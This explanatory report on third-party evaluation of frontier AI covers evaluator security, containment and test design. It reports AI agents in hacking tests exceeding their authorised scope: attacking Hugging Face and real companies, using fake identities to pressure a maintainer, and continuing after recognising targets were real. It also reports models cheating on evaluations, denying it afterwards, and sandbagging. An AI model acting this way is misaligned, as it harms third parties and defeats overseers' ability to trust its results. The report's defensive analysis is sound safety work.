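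Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer and nearly everything else to the developer and evaluator jointly. Their summary mentions duties for evaluators, but none of the duties on their list belongs to the evaluator alone. The evaluator has to do several things that no developer can do for it, such as keeping keys off personal computers and deciding which of its 15 people need access. Three or four would be enough for most projects. One person outside that group should be responsible for security, because testers in a hurry judge the risks of their own shortcuts poorly.

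The evaluator should take (a), ask for (b) on an isolated copy, and accept (c) only on the developer's own systems. If the developer offers to send the weights, the evaluator should say no.

### How METR keeps secrets

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes how METR protects the secrets of several rival developers day to day. METR has six confidentiality levels and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels, so that staff don't have to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They call its developer the playful-panda lab. Only the people testing a model can query it or see its answers, and they work on a private copy of METR's analysis code.

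New METR employees practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them about easy mistakes, such as putting a company's name in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Saying that METR doesn't have access to a model can also leak information, because people can work out by elimination which models it does have access to. Staff should not forecast on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets well.

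METR's technical measures are more conventional. Staff log in with phishing-resistant authentication, mostly from approved computers that run only approved programs. Alerts unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior. METR checks backgrounds and references when it hires, and tests and audits its security at least once a year.

These measures did not prevent two incidents that spring. In March a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in an app built with AI switched off the login check, and an intruder stole a key that gave access to public models. Over three weeks the intruder used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because very high usage and strange errors are normal in its work, and the free credits had no spending limit.

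In May, attackers began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. They seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a security flaw that gave access to a database of unpublished results. Someone had mistakenly put data from sensitive models into that database, so an intruder could have reached some of those models' outputs. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

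METR's classification scheme was sound, but it relied on people filing material correctly, which someone failed to do in May. The March breach began with a person the scheme treated as low-risk. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. It also published a frank account of what happened, after showing it to several AI companies and making minor changes to the wording. Evaluators that have never reported an incident are not necessarily safer than METR.

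### What a security certificate proves

By February METR held a SOC 2 Type I certification, which many customers of technology companies ask for. An accounting firm checks an organisation's controls against criteria for security and, if the organisation wishes, for confidentiality, privacy and two other areas. Type I covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and Type II also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

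ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, an organisation must identify its risks, choose controls, make people responsible for them and keep checking that they work. Outside auditors usually return every year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* list ISO/IEC 27001 beside ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems. An organisation could meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still protect confidential information poorly.

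A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certification is useful evidence that an evaluator takes security seriously and has documented its practices. But the evaluator largely decides which systems are examined, and neither scheme requires auditors to try to break in as a skilled attacker would. The schemes also weren't designed for risks specific to AI evaluation, such as transcripts that contain dangerous biological information.

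METR's March incident started on a personal server, which an examination of METR's own systems could easily have missed. The May incident came from a new bug and a filing error, and a Type I report on the design of controls gives little information about either. A developer should therefore ask an evaluator for the scope of its certificate, a Type II report if there is one, and the date and results of its last outside attack exercise. A small evaluator with API access may not be able to afford both a certificate and tests of its controls, and a short list of tested controls may be worth more than the certificate.

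### RAND's security levels

Certificates do not show how strong an attacker the defences could stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal or misuse a model's weights. It proposes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
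|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Those powers' highest-priority operations |

The security levels, introduced in 2024, are still in use. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to write a standard for SL5, the top level, that covers buildings, staff and suppliers as well as computers. Some of this takes years, so a company that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start planning its facilities and hardware now.

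Most of the developers' safety policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also name levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection, and Anthropic's explicitly included security among those protections. A model that crosses such a threshold therefore becomes harder for outside evaluators to access just when their testing matters most.

RAND wrote its security levels for developers. They would be a poor fit for an evaluator that holds only an API key, but they matter a great deal for one that holds model weights. A copy in a 15-person office is only as safe as that office, however well the developer guards the original, and an evaluator that size could not realistically stop a state from stealing it. This is the main reason to have the evaluator work where the developer keeps the weights instead of sending it a copy.

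### Working without taking copies

Other fields have long given outsiders controlled access to secrets. In American patent cases, experts may read a company's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, where every visit is logged and no copies may be taken away. Companies planning a merger share sensitive figures in "clean rooms". Banks under inspection by the European Central Bank must give the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* collects these precedents and argues that giving sensitive access inside a developer's offices can be safer than giving it remotely, because the developer doesn't have to send keys across the internet.

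An evaluator visiting an AI developer would use a company laptop with access only to what the work requires. The developer would log the sessions and check any files before releasing them, as research centres do with confidential health data. It might also keep the evaluator away from unrelated teams.

A remote enclave is meant to give similar protection without the travel. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads its test questions into a sealed part of a computer, whose hardware keeps the contents encrypted while the program runs. Each side first checks a cryptographic proof of which program is running, and the program then releases only the results that both agreed on. In principle, this hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Hurel and colleagues include such enclaves among their controls against theft, but developers have been slow to use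 them for evaluation.

Each method has a drawback for the evaluator. An enclave that releases only a score won't show why a model failed, and an evaluator who can't read the transcripts may not notice that the model refused or that a tool broke. A secure room allows more exploration, but the developer can see what the evaluator does. Hidden questions that run on the developer's machines may not stay hidden. The developer could also use its control over notes to slow down an investigation it dislikes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that such control can damage an assessment's independence, and mentions as one option escrow, in which a neutral party holds the notes. Enclaves are better for repeating a settled test, and secure rooms are better for open-ended investigation.

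### Checking and separating people

Physical controls can't stop people from remembering what they saw. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff before they get sensitive access, and matching what each person sees to their clearance or task. For most AI work, identity, background and conflict-of-interest checks should be enough. Testers need a government security clearance to handle classified material, such as in some tests involving nuclear weapons. This requirement shrinks an already tiny pool of testers because governments usually reserve clearances for their own citizens.

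Waiting periods are another option. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a similar wait before an evaluator joins one of the developer's competitors. It argues that a strong enough restriction could make evaluators less likely than the developer's own employees to take secrets to a competitor, since the employees may be free to change jobs immediately. That seems right for secrets people remember, though an evaluator who works with several companies has more opportunities to reveal something by accident.

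Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, the six METR employees inside the company work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may also work with other developers, but says it generally tries to share those details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

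*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that colleagues from outside the embedded team review its findings from time to time, in case the team has grown too close to its hosts. Strict separation between the team and those colleagues would prevent them from seeing the evidence. Giving one or two senior reviewers clearance in advance would solve most of this problem.

### Hidden questions and dangerous findings

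*Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how SecureBio protects its biology tests from the developers who use them. SecureBio keeps one set of questions private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, it may have seen the shared ones in training. SecureBio also plants canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help it trace leaked questions. When it runs private tests for developers, it withholds the answers and scoring rules and reports only overall figures, so that nobody can train a model to pass particular questions. Its contracts forbid training on any part of its tests, but it says its other precautions would still prevent harmful misuse if a company broke the contract.

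Findings need different treatment, because the developer has to learn enough to fix the problem. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators report dangerous abilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours, and that both sides agree on how and when to disclose them more widely. Computer security researchers already tell the manufacturer about a flaw, allow time for a repair and then publish. An AI evaluator could publish that it found a universal jailbreak, how many hours that took and when the developer fixed it, but leave out the jailbreak itself. For an open-weight model there may be no repair to wait for, so it makes sense to withhold the working details indefinitely.

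Someone also has to decide what is too dangerous to publish. SecureBio withholds material that advisers from universities, civil society and governments judge hazardous, or that falls within BioTIER, a reference set of content that models should refuse to provide. It doesn't let developers remove results to hide a poor performance, and it states whether any cuts affect its conclusions. This is better than leaving the decision to the developer, which has commercial reasons to call a finding dangerous. Readers still have to trust SecureBio's judgement, because letting them check it would mean publishing the hazardous material.

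### Security as a reason to refuse

Critics suspect that companies use security to keep embarrassing evidence from evaluators. When Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported concerns among researchers that leading developers could sway reviews by controlling access to sensitive information. The suspicion is hard to settle because, as a person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters, information they regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how risky a model is.

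Developers reply that an evaluator should prove it can protect secrets before it receives any. The Frontier Model Forum makes this a condition of effective assessment and wants evaluators to get only the minimum information they need. METR's two incidents support the demand for proof. METR is one of the most experienced evaluators and still put sensitive data in the wrong database, so developers have good reason to question newcomers closely. The case for limiting information is weaker, because evaluators often don't know what they need until they have seen something unexpected.

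According to Infobae, Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It says it instead gives outside evaluators deep access in return for their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a fair answer to a demand for full publication, but a company that also keeps evaluators out can't use the same defense.

Developers' behaviour suggests that security is only part of the reason they restrict access. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some large AI companies welcomed outside scrutiny while others allowed almost no access to their unreleased models. If security were the deciding factor, companies with similar secrets and enemies would presumably make more similar choices. Although Google paid for the project, the first recommendation RUSI draws from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access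 to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation.

Security is usually a good reason to change how a test is run, but seldom to refuse one altogether. A developer can sensibly decline to send its weights to an evaluator's small office. If it also refuses a supervised test on its own computers, with nothing leaving the room, it should have to name the remaining threat. Evaluators can encourage this by publishing a list of the access they requested, what they received and the reason for each refusal, worded to reveal no secrets.

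## Keeping the tested model contained

An evaluator that tests a model's hacking ability also has to protect people outside the test. In a typical test, an AI agent gets tools and instructions to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The target may be a single machine or a simulated network, called a cyber range. As in other capability tests, the evaluator usually switches off the public product's filters. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it from reaching other systems. If the sandbox has a gap, an unfiltered model that has been told to attack a target can reach the internet.

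Small risks add up because evaluators run so many simulations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes test rounds of thousands of simulations or more, with results typically due in 48 to 72 hours. The incidents it reports occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Test conditions can also make bad behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one hacking test, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

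### UK AISI's open-internet test

On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, running seven models 122 times in total. The agents had permission to attack the simulated networks named in their instructions, which also listed several systems as off limits. UK AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. The instructions didn't cover what else the agents could do online.

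Agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the models because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

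The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) says that the model used a login token another developer's agent had left in public, and that it registered accounts with outside services. It also put attack code meant for the range on a server reachable from the public internet, but the setup didn't work.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Later that day the institute cut off everyone's access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and UK AISI had no monitoring designed to track the runs in real time.

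No technical barrier separated the agents from the internet, so they didn't have to break out of the sandbox. The only boundary was an expectation that their instructions didn't mention. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. UK AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough. It has found no real-world harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

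The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the disabled filters. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports similar criticism, but notes that UK AISI released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. Outsiders can use these prompts to judge how much of the behaviour the instructions invited.

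### Irregular's accidental connection

Irregular's tests were supposed to be offline, and the models were told so in their prompts, but a misconfiguration left the internet connected. In one test, Irregular's engineers invented a company name and checked that it was not in use, but they missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Models from several developers attacked the real site in a handful of runs. One OpenAI model found credentials there and used them to operate the site.

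After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the review had missed. At least one of the tests had therefore been open to the internet about six months before anyone realised. A much wider search afterwards found nothing else as serious.

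| Claude model | Harm | Behaviour when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a real company, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Argued itself back into believing it was in a simulation |
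| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had revised that view and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. In one experiment, researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

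Irregular says the mix-up over the company name revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is a fair point about the models' ability, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real. One critic told The Record that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's account, which gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes.

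### OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened in OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI was testing several models, including a research model it never planned to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents had permission to attack the software in each task. They could also install software through an internal service connected to the internet, although OpenAI (2026) at first described their environment as "highly isolated". Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to escape the environment.

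METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 20 July its staff connected the alarm to the attack. An OpenAI team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI says in its technical report that an alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July agents crashed the internal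 service, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the hacking tests within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI was already using software to monitor models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

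### A containment procedure

On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how the company identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. Later that month OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to its testing partners.

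Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out more specific practices, which Anthropic has asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt. The following procedure is based on those practices and on what went wrong over the summer.

1. Write down the scope and agree on it with the developer. It should name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, and record whether the internet is on. Anthropic traced its incidents partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular on this last point. Give the model the same limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network turns out to be open. A model that reads "You do not have internet access" may conclude that everything it can reach is simulated.
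2. Confirm that the task has a solution within the scope, and give the model a way to stop. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the attack came from that group.
3. Check the isolation before every run. By default, the only connection out of the sandbox should be to the model itself. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
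4. Check fictional names and addresses against real ones every time, because people keep registering new domains. One check at the design stage was not enough for Irregular.
5. Keep the keys to the model outside the sandbox, and give each run its own temporary credentials for anything else. OpenAI's agents shared one login to the internal service. Afterwards, revoke the credentials and remove whatever the agents created, since later agents in UK AISI's test reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.
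6. Monitor the run live, with a monitor that knows the scope. Ordinary security tools flag most of what an agent does in a hacking test, including the permitted attacks. Watch the network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated.
7. Decide beforehand what ends a run, and who can restart it. Any action outside the scope should end it automatically. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An outside evaluator should pause first and investigate afterwards, because a lost run costs far less than a breach.
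8. Notify the affected organisations immediately, then the developer and the authorities. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and began notifying the organisations on Monday, which is a long time for a company with stolen credentials. UK AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 August, six days after stopping the tests. Agreeing on contacts and on how to share confidential transcripts in advance would save time.

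No single step would have prevented all of the incidents. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but OpenAI deliberately closed its sandbox and agents still found a way out. OpenAI's technical report therefore calls for several overlapping, independent controls. For an evaluator, the most useful pair of controls is probably a closed network and a live monitor that can end the run.

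### Is open internet access worth the danger?

Real attackers have open internet access, which is the main argument for giving it to tested models. According to Irregular, scenarios without it can become less realistic. A test could then understate what criminals would achieve with the model after release. This is a good reason to study some attacks online. The argument is weak when agents mainly need to download tools, as in UK AISI's test, because the evaluator can put the tools in the sandbox beforehand. Doing so is also safer than allowing a narrow connection for installing software, which was the weak point at OpenAI.

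UK AISI's incident showed that a model would try to deceive real people without being told to, which an ordinary offline test might have missed. But those people had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Anthropic later recreated parts of its own Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Evaluators can therefore observe a good deal of this behaviour without endangering anyone. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

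UK AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access, and says it already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Anthropic will consider internet access for unreleased models only after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Both conditions are sensible, although Anthropic's gives the developer a say in how outsiders test its model. The evaluator should say when a test was offline so that readers know the score may be too low.

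### Could stricter rules shut out small evaluators?

The procedure will be harder for a small evaluator than for a large one. Its staff have to build the sandbox, try to break it, run the monitor and answer alarms at night, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Pauses in testing also hurt a small firm, which may have little other work. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" after the incidents, according to Reuters.

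Anthropic's rules needn't affect most small evaluators. They cover organisations that use their own equipment to run hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards, but not teams that measure how often a public product refuses dangerous requests. An exemption for small organisations that do run hacking tests would be hard to defend, because an escaped agent can do the same damage whoever set it running. Experience and money don't guarantee containment, since the organisations that had incidents included a government institute, a specialist security company and a leading developer.

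It would be better to lend small evaluators a secure place to work. They could work on a developer's own premises, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours partly for their tighter security, and use the developer's sandbox and monitors instead of building their own. A government institute could also offer a shared cyber range, which would keep hidden test questions away from the developer but need public money. Developers should also publish their containment requirements and follow them in their own tests, as Anthropic says it does. An evaluator turned away on security grounds could then show which requirements it had met.

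## Designing a test whose result can be trusted

Suppose a developer says that its new model gives a novice little help with a dangerous laboratory task, and an outside evaluator wants to check. The claim is too vague to test until the evaluator decides who counts as a novice, what the task is, what help people would have without the model, and how much extra help still counts as "little". If the evaluator decides these points after seeing the results, they can choose definitions that support almost any conclusion.

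Test designers also need to know what decision depends on the result. According to UK AISI, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends working this out first when time, expertise or computing power is limited. For example, if the developer has promised stronger safeguards above a certain level of ability, the test only needs to show whether the model is above that level.

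### From the threat to the task

UK AISI starts with a risk model, which traces the path from an AI model's capability to real harm. It describes this approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing. In the laboratory example, the risk model would show where novices now get stuck and which of those obstacles the AI could remove.

Asking volunteers to carry out the dangerous task would itself be dangerous, so the evaluator needs a harmless stand-in, and experts have to check that it takes similar skills. One stand-in is rarely enough. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, and if biology is similar, a low score on one step shows little about the others.

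UK AISI sorted its tests into three tiers. The first tier, automated questions, took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results were worrying, the institute spent another week or two on second-tier manual work, including some testing by experts. The most serious cases went to a third tier, with several weeks of expert testing and sometimes a human uplift study. This approach saves a lot of effort, but a misleadingly low score in the first tier can end testing too early, which UK AISI listed as an open problem. A cautious evaluator could send a random sample of the reassuring results on to the second tier.

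### Comparing people with and without the model

The most direct test of the developer's claim is a human uplift study. The evaluator recruits people without relevant training and randomly assigns them to work either with the model and the internet or with the internet alone. If participants have too little time or no reason to try hard, both groups will fail and the model will appear useless.

If the developer meant that the model lacks the knowledge, participants should get the version that doesn't refuse. If it meant that the product is safe, they should use the public version.

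Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. The evaluator could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", although the data are also consistent with a rise from 10% to 34%. With 400 people in each group, the same success rates would give an interval of about 5 to 15 points. Few evaluators can recruit 800 people for a laboratory study, so many such studies will be inconclusive.

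The evaluator should therefore set the threshold in advance. If "little help" means a rise of less than 10 points, the study supports the claim only if the whole interval lies below 10, and contradicts it if the whole interval lies above 10. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. UK AISI similarly aims to decide beforehand which results would put a model over each of its capability thresholds.

Repeats matter just as much in automated tests. If a model fails ten independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Even a 1% success rate may be dangerous, since someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests also reporting the expected cost of a success, which would be $2,500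 at $50 per attempt and a 2% success rate. This figure is most useful for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked. It is less useful for laboratory work, where a novice may not be able to tell which of 50 answers is the good one.

### How a weak set-up gives false reassurance

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim being tested. To find out what a model can do, testers should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could plausibly have. To compare models, they should give each one the same tasks, scoring and budget, and use one harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that the kind of attacker they have in mind could credibly mount.

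OpenAI illustrates the effect of budget with UK AISI's tests on a cyber range. Budgets are measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Suppose an evaluator would raise the alarm if a model completed 12 steps of a simulated attack, and the model completed 10 on the smaller budget. A 59% improvement would take it to about 16, well above the threshold. An evaluator who tested only with the smaller budget would miss this, even if the scoring were correct.

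The harness can have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant details of earlier work as a run gets longer. OpenAI wants testers to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising as they improve the set-up.

More elicitation doesn't always make a result more accurate. Testers who refine their prompts on the tasks they later score will overestimate the model, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for each purpose. An expert's harness may also get more out of the model than a novice could. UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users, but a novice might also download a harness that an expert has shared, so it makes sense to report results with both the novice prompts and the expert harness. If the model does badly even with expert help, a novice probably won't get much out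 of it, but if it does well, the evaluator still needs the study with people.

OpenAI's advice is sound, but OpenAI is one of the companies being tested. It asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but evaluators should also try harnesses that OpenAI didn't write. OpenAI also warns that an excessive budget can exaggerate the danger of an attack on its safeguards. Evaluators can avoid a later dispute about this by justifying the budget before the test with an estimate of what the attacker could afford.

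### Models that cheat

A test can understate or overstate a model's ability, and evaluators have to watch for both errors. Refusals, broken tasks and weak elicitation make a model look less able than it is, so they are the main reason to doubt a finding that it gives "little help". Cheating usually makes a model look more able. The tools that bring out a model's full ability also make cheating easier because, as NIST points out, an agent that can write and run code has many more ways to find an unintended solution.

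UK AISI studied the problem in its hacking tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The researchers did not prompt any model to cheat. They had another AI model review the full record of each run, including reasoning and actions. They revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had found by hand.

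All five models that UK AISI tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not targets, and probed the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which UK AISI attributes to differences in training. The true rates could be higher because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

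When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI therefore has people review the records behind its published capability results. To its knowledge, cheating has not inflated those results, but it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

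A configuration mistake made the task in one test impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage.

Cheating can also make a result almost meaningless. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers removed successes that came from cheating. The effect was much larger when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness.

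| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these three figures robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably gives too low an estimate, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers, which an outside test is supposed to check.

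A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, though evaluators working to a release date may not have time. Training may also reduce cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, while models from several other companies scored 10% or more. These rates aren't comparable with UK AISI's because the tasks were different. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less in tests, they may have learned to evade detection.

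### Tests that have become too easy

An easy test can support the claim that models give little help, as long as they fail it. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure probably can't guide a novice through it. Once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the test no longer supports that claim, but it doesn't show that novices would succeed with a model's help either. The evaluator then has to build a harder test or run the expensive study with people.

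METR's time horizons have the same problem. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*. As models approached that limit, few tasks were hard enough to show where the models would start to fail. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

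Harder tasks are expensive, largely because someone has to measure how long people take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon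 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These judgement tasks are a welcome addition because a model that writes excellent code may still choose poor experiments. But a computer can't easily mark them, so the result depends on the marker's taste. METR's staff may have high standards for evaluations, or they may have fixed ideas about what a good one looks like. It would help to have outside experts mark the work without knowing whether a person or a model produced it.

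The time scale can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean models are improving at a steady rate.

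### Models that recognise the test or hold back

A model that recognises a test may also sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than it can. UK AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when prompted to, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This doesn't show that they would do it unprompted in a real evaluation.

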